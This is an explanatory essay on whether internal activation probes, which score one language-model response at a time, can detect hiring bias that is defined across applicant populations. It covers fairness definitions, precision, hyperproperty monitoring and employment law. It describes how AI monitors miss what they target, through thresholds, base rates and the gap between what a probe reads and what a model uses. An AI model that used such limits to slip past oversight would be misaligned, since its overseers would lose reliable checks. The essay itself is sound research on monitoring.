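# Can monitors that read one response at a time detect bias defined across populations?

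## Bias, groups and monitors that read a model's internal activity

An internal monitor reads the numbers a language model computes while handling a request and returns a score or a flag for that one response. AI companies developed these monitors to catch misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. They need little extra computation because the model computes the numbers anyway, and they may pick up things that the written answer leaves out, so they are an obvious candidate for detecting bias.

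Much of what people mean by bias, however, is a difference between groups. Suppose an employer's software invites 40 percent of applicants from one group to interview and 30 percent from another. That ten-point gap is a disparity, a difference between groups in some rate. Someone can find it only by sorting many decisions by a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or gender, that defines the groups) and comparing the rates, not by examining a single rejection.

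A monitor that detects biased decisions won't necessarily detect a gap between groups, because gaps can have other causes and biased decisions don't always widen them. Monitoring single responses can still be useful for studying groups, since thousands of weak individual scores can sometimes add up to a usable estimate.

Hiring is the main example here, partly because researchers have studied it closely and claims of hiring bias have reached the courts. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use that software.

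### How a language model answers yes or no

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, software picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

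A decision is a very short piece of generated text. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models a real job posting and a fictitious candidate profile, and told them to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "yes" and 0.40 to "no" for one applicant. If the software samples from these probabilities, the applicant gets a "yes" in about six runs out of ten. Gao and colleagues had the software always choose the more likely word, so this applicant would get a "yes" every time.

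Bias affects decisions differently depending on whether the software samples the model's answer or always takes the likelier word. Suppose that changing the name on a résumé lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.52. Under sampling, the applicant gets on average eight fewer interviews per hundred runs. If the software always takes the likelier word, the applicant still gets an interview every time, because "yes" is still more likely. A further fall to 0.48 would mean the applicant is rejected every time.

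### What an internal monitor takes in and returns

The network passes its input text through a series of layers before producing the final probabilities. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is often several thousand numbers long. If the lists are 4,000 numbers long, an 800-token résumé produces 3.2 million activations at a single layer.

The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest design. The probe multiplies each token's list of activations by a fixed list of weights, which come from training on labelled examples, and adds up the products to get one number per token. It averages those numbers over the tokens and converts the average to a score between 0 and 1. Written out, with x₁ to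 xₙ for the activations of the n tokens, w for the weights, b for a constant and σ for the function that squeezes any number into that range:

score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b )

The monitor raises a flag if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Every x in the formula comes from the same response, so the formula includes no data from a second applicant. The weights may reflect patterns across the many training examples, but the score on a new response depends on that response alone.

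Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyber-offensive prompts sent to Google's Gemini. The best ones made fewer errors than a language model on the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google drew on this work for probes it now runs on the live service. An operator can connect a probe inline, so that it can stop the model in the middle of a response, or asynchronously, so that it only observes and records. The software package *Undercurrent* (2026) supports both. In hiring, an inline probe could stop a rejection before it reaches anyone, and an asynchronous probe could keep a log for later analysis.

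*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that probes give stable verdicts on a fixed input even when the computer running the model changes its batch size or numerical precision. But these changes can alter the text the model generates, so a monitor that reads generated tokens may reach a different verdict.

Researchers have already applied the method to bias. One of the baselines in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) is a classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether its response is biased or fair, where an answer that preserves uncertainty counts as fair. Each label applies to a single answer, which suits a per-response monitor well.

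A hiring model's written reasoning can also fail to reveal bias, which is a good reason to look inside the model instead. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that in one setting Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percent more often. They read the model's reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision flipped with the demographic signal, and none of it acknowledged race or gender. In open-weight models, where they could edit the activations, neutralising the patterns that correlate with race and gender typically brought the gap below 1 percent. So the activations held information that mattered to the decisions, but it is harder to establish whether a monitor can use that information to tell which decisions it changed.

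### Error rates, base rates and the precision of a flag

Any monitor makes mistakes, and four quantities describe them. As an example, we can imagine a batch of 2,000 responses and assume for now that someone knows which are biased.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other responses | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of biased responses that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of other responses that it flags, 95 of 1,900, or 5 percent. The base rate is the share of all responses that are biased, 100 of 2,000, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 175, or about 46 percent. More than half the flags are therefore wrong, even though the true and false positive rates look good.

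Precision depends heavily on the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, uses the standard formula, in which π is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If only 20 of the 2,000 responses were biased, the same monitor would flag 16 of them along with 99 others, and its precision would drop to 14 percent. Real detectors can also have low precision when the errors they look for are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for verifying citations, puts GPT-5.1's precision at 4.0 percent when 2 percent of entries are bad, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer bad entries, but its precision is 9.3 percent because it raises far fewer false alarms.

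A monitor's performance also depends on its alarm threshold, which a common measure of monitor quality, the AUROC, does not take into account. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors on AI agents with thresholds fixed in advance for a 5 percent false-alarm limit. On two benchmarks, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64 and 72 percent of the positive cases. On a third, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 positive cases. That last test was slightly smaller than its design required, so its result is better treated as a warning than as a precise estimate of the detection rate.

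Gao also shows how false alarms accumulate when monitors check one task several times. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40 percent chance of at least one. A hiring system that summarises, rates, ranks and then decides on the same application would have a version of this problem.

All of these calculations rely on the left-hand column of the table, where someone has sorted the responses into biased and other. A person can usually classify a request to write malicious software by reading the text, but can't tell from a one-word rejection of a qualified applicant whether it was biased.

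### Three screeners

Three invented screening models show why. Each one judges 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B.

With Screener One, a name typical of group A raises an applicant's chance of an interview. Groups A and B send in equally strong applications, but the screener selects 400 applicants from A and 300 from B.

Screener Two does not use the name. It selects 60 percent of applicants with an unbroken employment record and 10 percent of those without one, whatever their group. In group A, 600 people have an unbroken record and get 360 interviews, and the other 400 get 40. In group B, 400 people have an unbroken record and get 240 interviews, and the other 600 get 60. The totals are again 400 interviews for group A and 300 for group B.

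Screener Three uses the name to favor group A for office jobs and group B for warehouse jobs. Half of each group applies for each type of job. For the office jobs, it selects 200 of the 500 applicants from A and 150 of the 500 from B. For the warehouse jobs, it selects 150 from A and 200 from B. Each group gets 350 interviews in total.

| | Interviews, group A | Interviews, group B | Gap | Would another name change some decisions? |
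|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener One | 400 | 300 | 10 points | Yes |
| Screener Two | 400 | 300 | 10 points | No |
| Screener Three | 350 | 350 | None | Yes |

Screener One has the clearest real counterpart. Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, output "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White-coded names than for Black-coded ones. Every tested model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black-coded names, of up to 3.01 points.

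The direction of the bias also depends on what the model is asked to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models for salary estimates on matched résumés, and every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average. The male and female versions also differed in descriptive wording, which accounts for part of the gap.

Even here the disparity is a net figure. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two profiles differently in 1,396 of the pairs. Only the White-coded name got a "yes" in 953 of them, and only the Black-coded name did in 443. The 2.12-point gap is the difference between these counts, 510 pairs, as a share of all 24,024. Someone who had all 1,396 pairs but did not know which name each one favored could not work out the size or direction of the gap.

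Under American employment law, an employer may defend a disparity like Screener Two's by showing that it comes from job-related criteria. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) used about 60,000 synthetic résumés, built from US population statistics, to separate three ways that gender or race can affect a model's score: through qualifications such as education and experience, through proxies such as name and address, and directly. The effect ran through qualifications alone in only 6 of the 120 evaluations. Mixtures were much more common, so a real screener is likely to behave partly like Screener One and partly like Screener Two. Whether it is fair to reward unbroken employment depends on the job and on why people have gaps in their records, which are facts outside the model.

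Evidence for Screener Three comes from both people and models. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies. On average the companies contacted men and women about equally often, but some favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men's and women's contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

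Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked six language models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for 332,044 Indian job postings. They then adjusted each model's threshold so that women received half of the callbacks. Men and women still received callbacks for different mixes of occupations. The dissimilarity index, which is 0 when the two mixes are the same and 1 when they do not overlap, ranged from 0.21 to 0.38 across the models. For Screener Three, which has two types of job, the index is 0.14. Not all of the models' choices reflected gender, since reversing the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt moved one model's female callback rate from 1 percent to nearly 100. Llama-3.1 barely changed under the same test.

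A perfect monitor would flag every decision the name altered and no others. It would raise flags on Screener One, where there is a gap, but none on Screener Two, where the gap is just as large. It would also raise flags on Screener Three, even though the overall rates are equal. Someone who saw only the interview totals would do no better, because Screeners One and Two have identical totals and Screener Three looks fair.

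People may want to use such a monitor for three purposes. The first is to flag a response so that a person can review that applicant's case. The second is to estimate a disparity by combining the monitor's scores over many responses. The third is to certify a model, which means taking a lack of flags as evidence that the model treats the groups fairly.

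## Which definitions of bias apply to one response and which to a population

Whether a monitor can serve any of these purposes depends on the definition of bias. A single sentence can demean a group. Unequal treatment involves at least two people, or one person described in two ways. A gap in interview rates exists only across a pool of applicants.

Let G be an applicant's group (A or B), D the decision (1 for an interview, 0 for a rejection) and Y the true outcome, such as whether the applicant would do the job well (1) or not (0). P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that an applicant from group A gets an interview.

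### Bias within one response

If a model advises a landlord that people of a certain nationality never pay their rent, a reader needs no other response to find the bias. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, turned this kind of bias into a number. Three language models act as judges and rate each response from 0 to 1 on three points: whether it applies different standards to the social groups it mentions (f₁), whether it denies or restricts opportunities because of group membership (f₂), and whether it ranks or devalues groups (f₃). The fairness index is

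F = √( (f₁² + f₂² + f₃²) / 3 )

Squaring gives extra weight to a single severe fault. A response with 0.9 on one point and 0 on the others has an index of 0.52, compared with a plain average of 0.30. Over 901 socially sensitive prompts, the average index ranged from 0.035 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.316 for Llama 3.1 405B. A model can also get a low index by refusing to answer.

An index like this suits a per-response monitor because the judges use only one prompt and one response. The labels are still somewhat subjective. When two judges ranked the same responses by unfairness, the average correlation between their rankings ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 across pairs of judges, where 1 means identical rankings.

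Abhishek and colleagues deliberately exclude group statistics such as demographic parity from their scope. Their index also has little text to score in hiring. When Screener One rejects someone, its whole response is "no", which would presumably get an index of 0.

### Bias between two responses

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. They assume a measure d(x, y) of how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, where 0 means not at all. For a yes-or-no decision, let p(x) be the probability that person x gets a yes. One version of their condition is

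|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

This condition is called individual fairness. In the earlier résumé example, the chance of a "yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.52 when the name changes. If names are irrelevant to the job, the distance d between the two versions is 0, so a system that samples its answers violates the condition by 0.08. A system that always picks the likelier word satisfies the condition here because it answers "yes" to both versions. If the second probability fell below one half, that system would answer "no" to the second version, which would be the largest violation possible.

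Finding d is hard. For example, it is unclear how similar two equally skilled applicants are if one of them spent three years caring for a parent. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could propose d and that the public should be able to debate it. Binns (2019) writes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the difficulty of finding d has arguably held back the practical use of individual fairness. Some researchers have tried to learn d from data or from the judgements of a panel of ethical experts.

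Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a person with the same person in an imagined world where they belonged to another group. If x stands for everything known about an applicant from group A, and D(G←B) for the decision in the world where that applicant's group is B, the condition is

P( D(G←A) = 1 | x, G = A ) = P( D(G←B) = 1 | x, G = A )

Counterfactual fairness requires imagining that everything group membership causes changes too, not just the name on a résumé. Screener Two ignores names, so it makes the same decision on both members of a matched pair (two inputs that are alike except for the signal of a protected attribute). But suppose past discrimination is why group B has more gaps in employment. Then some applicants from B would have had unbroken records if they had belonged to A, and Screener Two would have been more likely to interview them.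 In that case it fails counterfactual fairness even though changing the name doesn't affect its decisions.

Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group, even though it never considers race.

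To apply the definition, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how group membership and other factors produce a person's features. The analyst uses those features to infer the person's hidden background factors, then changes the group in the equations and computes the new features and decision. Kusner and colleagues call the choice of equations a strong assumption. The equations describe society, so nobody can derive them from the activations behind a decision.

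A simpler approach is to edit the text and run the model again. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, did this for models that detect hate speech. They replaced the words that identify a group and measured how far the probability of the model's original verdict moved:

IU(x) = | p(x) − average of p(x′) |

IU stands for individual unfairness, p is the probability of that verdict, and x′ ranges over the versions of the text that mention other groups. Every text gets its own score, so someone could train a monitor to predict it, but calculating the score takes at least one extra run.

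Tests of political bias also compare responses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair approaching one topic from opposing political perspectives. A grading model compared the two answers on depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score, although either answer might be acceptable alone. Even-handedness scores ranged from 66 percent for Llama 4 to 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These prompts are less closely matched than résumés with swapped names, because the evidence for two political positions can differ in strength. The researchers also counted refusals, which are visible in a single response.

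### Bias across a population

Demographic parity is the simplest of the group definitions. It requires equal rates of the favourable decision:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Screeners One and Two both fail, with rates of 0.40 and 0.30. In practice an auditor allows some tolerance, and *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) requires only that the rates differ by no more than a chosen amount ε. It also covers conditional statistical parity, which takes relevant background factors into account. If an unbroken employment record counts as relevant, Screener Two passes this version, because it interviews both groups at the same rate among people with such a record, and also among people without one.

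A system can meet demographic parity and still be unfair. An employer could interview the same share of applicants from two groups, but choose the strongest applicants from one and random applicants from the other. Dwork and colleagues describe a variant in which an employer picks unqualified people from a group to build a case for rejecting that group later. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that when the share of people with the good outcome differs between groups, even a system that predicts every outcome correctly violates demographic parity.

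Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead. It requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1 the formula compares true positive rates, and with y = 0 it compares false positive rates. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that covers only y = 1. In hiring, it would require that people who would do the job well have the same chance of an interview in both groups. This is hard to check because an employer rarely finds out how well the people it rejected would have done.

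Calibration within groups applies to systems that give a score S, such as an estimated chance of success. It requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

If 70 percent of the applicants from group A with a score of 0.7 would succeed, then 70 percent of those from group B with that score should too. Hardt and colleagues note that a score with this property will in general violate equalized odds.

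Text can also be skewed across many responses. One story about a female nurse is unobjectionable, but a reader may object if a model makes the nurse a woman in 98 stories out of 100, depending on whether the fair comparison is the actual share of women in nursing, an even split or something else. A monitor may learn more about this skew from the activations behind one story than from its text. When the model is about to write "she" or "he" about the nurse, the monitor may be able to read off that "she" has a probability of 0.98. This works best when a single word settles the character's gender. Someone has to collect many stories if the name, the pronoun and a mention of a husband all contribute, or if the question is about stories in general rather than one prompt.

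Bias measured on pairs of texts can fall while bias measured across groups rises. Wang and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on extra copies of texts with the group words swapped. The method is meant to reduce individual unfairness, and for race the average fell from 3.17 to 0.50. But the gap in false positive rates between texts about Black and white people rose from 0.50 to 5.88 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates rose from 10.04 to 18.45. A monitor that flagged predictions sensitive to the group words would have raised fewer flags on the retrained model, even though the gaps in error rates had grown.

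### What each definition needs

The definitions differ in the information needed to check them. In the table, a "second run" means running the model again, beyond its normal use, on an edited, opposing or repeated prompt.

| Definition | Group labels | True outcomes | A second run | The applicant population | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment in the text | No | No | No | No | A standard for judging the text |
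| Individual fairness | No | No | Yes | No | A measure of similarity |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes | No | Yes | No | A causal model |
| Political even-handedness | Which side each prompt takes | No | Yes | No | A standard for comparing answers |
| Demographic parity | Yes | No | No | Yes | A tolerance |
| Equalized odds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A tolerance |
| Calibration within groups | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Scores, not only decisions |
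| Skew in generated text | Yes, for the characters | No | Yes, many | No | A reference rate |

Only the definition in the first row can be applied with just a response and a standard for judging it. For the rows that need a second run, a per-response monitor might learn to predict what that run would show. This would require the activations behind one response to contain signs of how the model would have treated another input, which researchers can test. For the rows that need the applicant population, training cannot make up for the monitor not having that population's data.

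### One model, two applicant pools

Suppose two employers use Screener Two, which selects 60 percent of applicants with an unbroken employment record for interviews and 10 percent of the rest. Each employer has 1,000 applicants from each group, but the pools differ.

| | Unbroken records, group A | Unbroken records, group B | Interviews, group A | Interviews, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 600 | 400 | 400 | 300 |
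| Second employer | 500 | 500 | 350 | 350 |

The first employer has a ten-point gap and the second has none, although both run the same model. If one person sends the same application to both, the model computes the same activations and gives the same probability of an interview. Any monitor that reads only those activations returns the same score at both employers, so it cannot be right at both about whether the system meets demographic parity.

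The same argument works for any model. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives application x an interview. A group's interview rate is the average of p(x) over the applications that its members send in:

P(D = 1 | G = g) = Σ p(x) · P(x | G = g)

The sum runs over all possible applications. The model determines p(x), which a monitor could in principle read perfectly. The other factor, P(x | G = g), is the share of group g that submits application x, and it depends on the applicant pool. Changing the pool can therefore change the gap without changing the model's activations on any application.

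If an engineer retrained the monitor for each employer, its answers might differ, but the difference would come from the data about each pool.

Collecting the scores does not always reveal the gap either. Both employers have 1,000 applicants with unbroken records and 1,000 without, and both hold 700 interviews. If the applications contain no clues to group membership, the two employers' complete logs of scores will look alike, apart from chance differences. Finding the gap then requires group labels from another source. If the applications do contain clues, such as names, a large log may be enough to estimate the gap.

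Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap a system can produce while treating similar individuals similarly is the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the least total change that would turn one group's mix of applicants into the other's. The exact result assumes that d is a proper distance and never exceeds 1. Suppose d is 0.5 between people with and without an unbroken record, and 0 between people with the same kind of record. At the first employer, 20 percent of one group would have to change records, at a distance of 0.5 each, so the largest possible gap is 0.2 × 0.5, or ten percentage points. Screener Two produces exactly that gap and still satisfies individual fairness. At the second employer, the groups have the same mix, so the largest possible gap is zero.

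True outcomes can vary in the same way. Suppose that 500 people in each group of the second employer's pool would do the job well. In one scenario, 400 of those 500 in each group have unbroken records. Screener Two then interviews 50 percent of the capable applicants and 20 percent of the others in each group, which satisfies equalized odds. In another scenario, nothing changes for group A, but only 200 of the capable people in group B have unbroken records, perhaps because many of them took time off to raise children. Screener Two now interviews 30 percent of the capable applicants from B and 40 percent of the others.

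Calibration can fail along with equalized odds. If Screener Two also gave everyone with an unbroken record a score of 0.8, that score would be accurate for both groups in the first scenario. In the second, only 40 percent of the people in group B with that score would do the job well, even though the applications, decisions and activations are the same in both scenarios.

Group statistics have the opposite weakness. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on how decisions, groups and true outcomes occur together. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, such a criterion uses only the share of the population in each of the eight possible combinations. Hardt and colleagues proved that no oblivious test can distinguish certain systems that work differently and that people may judge differently. To tell Screener One from Screener Two, an auditor has to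 examine the model or run it on edited applications.

### Hyperproperties and what a monitor can know

Computer scientists who verify software met a similar problem in security. They call the record of one run of a program a trace. A trace property is one that each trace has or lacks by itself, such as "the response contains no slurs". Some requirements, including many about secrecy, concern several runs at once, and Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named these hyperproperties. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) classifies individual fairness as a hyperproperty because checking it involves comparing runs.

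Suppose the rule is that two résumés with different names but the same content must get the same decision. A monitor that compares runs can detect a violation from one such pair with opposite decisions, but it can never confirm that the system follows the rule, since the next pair may break it.

For some rules a monitor cannot even detect violations. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, studied rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that relation F holds between them at every step", which they write as

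∀π ∃π′ □F

They proved that nobody can monitor such a rule from outside if and only if F is serial and non-reflexive. Serial means that every possible state has some state it can pair with, and non-reflexive means that at least one state cannot pair with itself.

Suppose a hiring rule requires every decision to have a counterpart, meaning the same decision about someone from the other group with the same qualifications. Any decision could have a counterpart, and no decision counts as its own. If the variety of possible applicants is unlimited, a monitor can never give a final verdict on whether the decisions follow this rule. Even after a million decisions, it can't confirm a violation, because a missing counterpart may still turn up, and it can't confirm compliance, because the next decision may never get a counterpart.

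The theorem assumes a black-box monitor, which has no information about the runs the system can produce. Stucki and colleagues showed that such information can make monitoring possible again. Their main example is data minimisation, the principle that a program should collect only the data it uses. A program might ask for an applicant's name and test score but decide on the score alone. No number of observed runs can prove that the name is irrelevant, because it might matter at some score that nobody has tried. Someone with the program's code can establish that it never uses the name and report a violation of the principle. Stucki and colleagues call a monitor with partial knowledge of this kind a gray-box monitor. It is sound but sometimes has to answer "unknown". If the range of possible inputs is infinite, even a monitor with full knowledge of the program cannot confirm from finitely many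 runs that the program obeys the principle.

An internal monitor reads a model's activations, which describe one run in great detail. That alone does not make it a gray-box monitor, which has information about other possible runs. An auditor can get closer to gray-box monitoring by running the model again on an edited application, or by studying how the model's weights process names.

The comparison with hyperproperties is limited because demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration are about frequencies. A ten-point gap does not depend on whether some particular run exists. According to *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), the finite-automata monitors used in traditional runtime verification cannot check statistical properties like these. Other monitors can if they receive the right data. *FairMon* (2026), for example, tracks fairness measures as decisions come in. Its demonstration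 uses COMPAS, a criminal reoffending dataset that records each person's group and whether they reoffended. So group fairness is not impossible to monitor in the sense of Stucki and colleagues' theorem. Researchers have also extended hyperproperties beyond yes-or-no statements, as in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026).

Knowledge of the system also helps less with group fairness than with data minimisation. *Fairness as a Program Property* checks group fairness in advance using both the program and a model of the population. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) does the same and compares two sets of runs, one for applicants from a minority and one for everyone else. Without a population model, complete knowledge of Screener Two would be enough to prove that it ignores names, but not to work out the gap at either employer.

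### Whether a gap is unfair

Philosophers disagree about whether a gap between groups is unfair in itself. The answer partly determines whether a monitor that raises no flags on Screener Two has missed a bias.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness. He imagines people in two rooms, where each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor assigns each person the chance marked on their coin and predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. This predictor seems as fair as any could be, because it uses all the relevant information about each person and ignores which room they are in.

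Suppose Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125, and Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as marked, ten people in each room get heads. The predictor predicts heads for 60 percent of Room A and 50 percent of Room B, which violates demographic parity. Its true positive rate is 90 percent in Room A and 60 percent in Room B, and its false positive rates are 30 and 40 percent, which violates equalized odds. Of the criteria above, it satisfies only calibration within groups.

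The example shows that a fair predictor can break these criteria, but not that real systems which break them are fair. Real résumés aren't marked with a true chance of success, and in the example the people in one room have no history of mistreating those in the other. A large gap can still be good evidence that something is wrong, either in the system or in how people got their qualifications. But if Hedden is right, an auditor who finds a gap at the first employer has a reason to investigate but has not yet found an injustice.

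Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) treats bias as roughly a systematic departure from a norm or standard, which helps explain why people talk past each other here. Either a process or its outcome can be biased without the other being biased. Screener Three has a biased process, since it uses the name, but its overall totals are even. Screener Two's process follows the norm of ignoring names, but its outcome at the first employer departs from the norm of equal rates. Someone who calls a system biased should therefore be able to name the standard it departs from. Someone who says a monitor detects bias should also be able to name the standard, because the claim may be true for one standard and false for another.

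Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. His opening example is an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man who then doesn't get an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who did. Binns attributes the apparent conflict between group and individual fairness to unstated assumptions about why the groups differ and what the decision is for. In a passage that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) quotes, he reasons that an egalitarian who wants to remove luck from how society distributes opportunities is also committed to treating like cases alike.

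For Screener Two, the difference in interview rates can be acceptable under both kinds of fairness if gaps in employment predict poor work. But if group B has more gaps because earlier employers discriminated against it, an applicant from B with a gap may be relevantly similar to an applicant from A without one. If d reflects that similarity, individual fairness also supports more equal rates. Dwork and colleagues suggested a similar approach, adjusting the measure of similarity to allow for potential that people had no chance to develop.

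Even if individual and group fairness rest on the same values, checking them requires different information. Binns's argument therefore gives no reason to use a per-response monitor in place of group statistics.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law draws a similar line. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting a job applicant because of race. Disparate impact means using a practice that disproportionately disadvantages one group, whatever the intention, when the employer cannot show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

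A traditional rule of thumb for disparate impact compares the selection rates of two groups. Hardt and colleagues describe a version in which a system fails if one group's rate is no more than 80 percent of the other's. At the first employer, Screener Two interviews 30 percent of group B and 40 percent of group A, a ratio of 75 percent, so it fails. At the second employer the ratio is 100 percent, so it passes. The same software could therefore expose one employer to a disparate impact claim and not the other.

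Disparate treatment is closer to what a per-response monitor might detect, but the match is only approximate. Under Title VII, race can be an unlawful motivating factor even if the employer would have made the same decision without it, although this limits what the applicant can recover. A monitor that flagged a decision only if changing the applicant's name would reverse it would miss such cases. Plaintiffs can also use group statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, so population data matters for both kinds of claim.

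The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies by executive order to give such enforcement low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, moved to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. But an executive order cannot amend a statute, so applicants can still sue on these grounds themselves.

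## What a detector trained on activations measures

A probe learns its weights from labelled examples, so a flag means that the new activations resemble those that had a certain label in training. Two detectors that use the same arithmetic can measure different things if one was trained on labels for the applicant's group and the other on labels for stereotyped answers, and neither set of labels records a gap in interview rates between groups.

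### Probes for a protected attribute

The simplest label is a person's group. An auditor runs the model on résumés with names typical of group A and on others with names typical of group B, records the activations at one layer, and averages them within each group. Call the averages μ_A and μ_B, and the point halfway between them m. The difference-in-means direction w points from B's average to A's, and the score of a new activation x is its position along that direction:

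w = (μ_A − μ_B) / ‖μ_A − μ_B‖

score(x) = w · (x − m)

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, with μ_A = (5, 5) and μ_B = (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so w = (0.6, 0.8), and the midpoint m is (3.5, 3). A new résumé with activation (5, 4) differs from the midpoint by (1.5, 1) and scores 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.7. Group A's average scores 2.5 and group B's scores −2.5, so the probe assigns this applicant to group A.

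The direction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of training résumés, not only the name. Suppose the first number in the activation is 1 for a group A name and 0 for a group B name, and the second is 5 for an unbroken employment record and 0 for a record with gaps. In the first employer's pool, 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have unbroken records, so the averages are (1, 3) and (0, 2). These differ by 1 in each number, so the direction gives the name and the record equal weight. But the second number varies more, so it dominates the score. The probe assigns everyone with an unbroken record to group A and everyone else to group B, which is correct for 60 percent of applicants. An auditor can avoid this by training on matched pairs, because the averages then differ only in the name.

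### Encoded information and used information

A probe that identifies the applicant's group every time shows that the model's activations encode the group, but not that the model's decisions depend on it. A language model processes all the text it receives, including the applicant's name, which can indicate the group. It needs the name for ordinary tasks such as addressing a letter.

In the example above, suppose two models compute the same activations, and each then multiplies an activation by fixed weights r to get an interview score. In the first model r = (0.6, 0.8), so the average applicant from group A scores 7 and the average applicant from group B scores 2. In the second r = (0.8, −0.6), and both averages score 1. The probe returns identical results on the two models, although the group direction determines the score in the first and has no effect on it in the second. A more accurate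 probe would not distinguish them either, because its formula does not include r.

A linear probe can also miss an attribute that the model does use, for instance because no single direction captures how the model encodes it, or because the model encodes it at a layer the auditor did not check.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as a word's part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions changed. How accurately a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on it. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022) discusses this difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses as a central limitation of probing. For résumés, the evidence that models use race and gender comes from Karvonen and Marks's edits to the activations, not from the accuracy of a probe.

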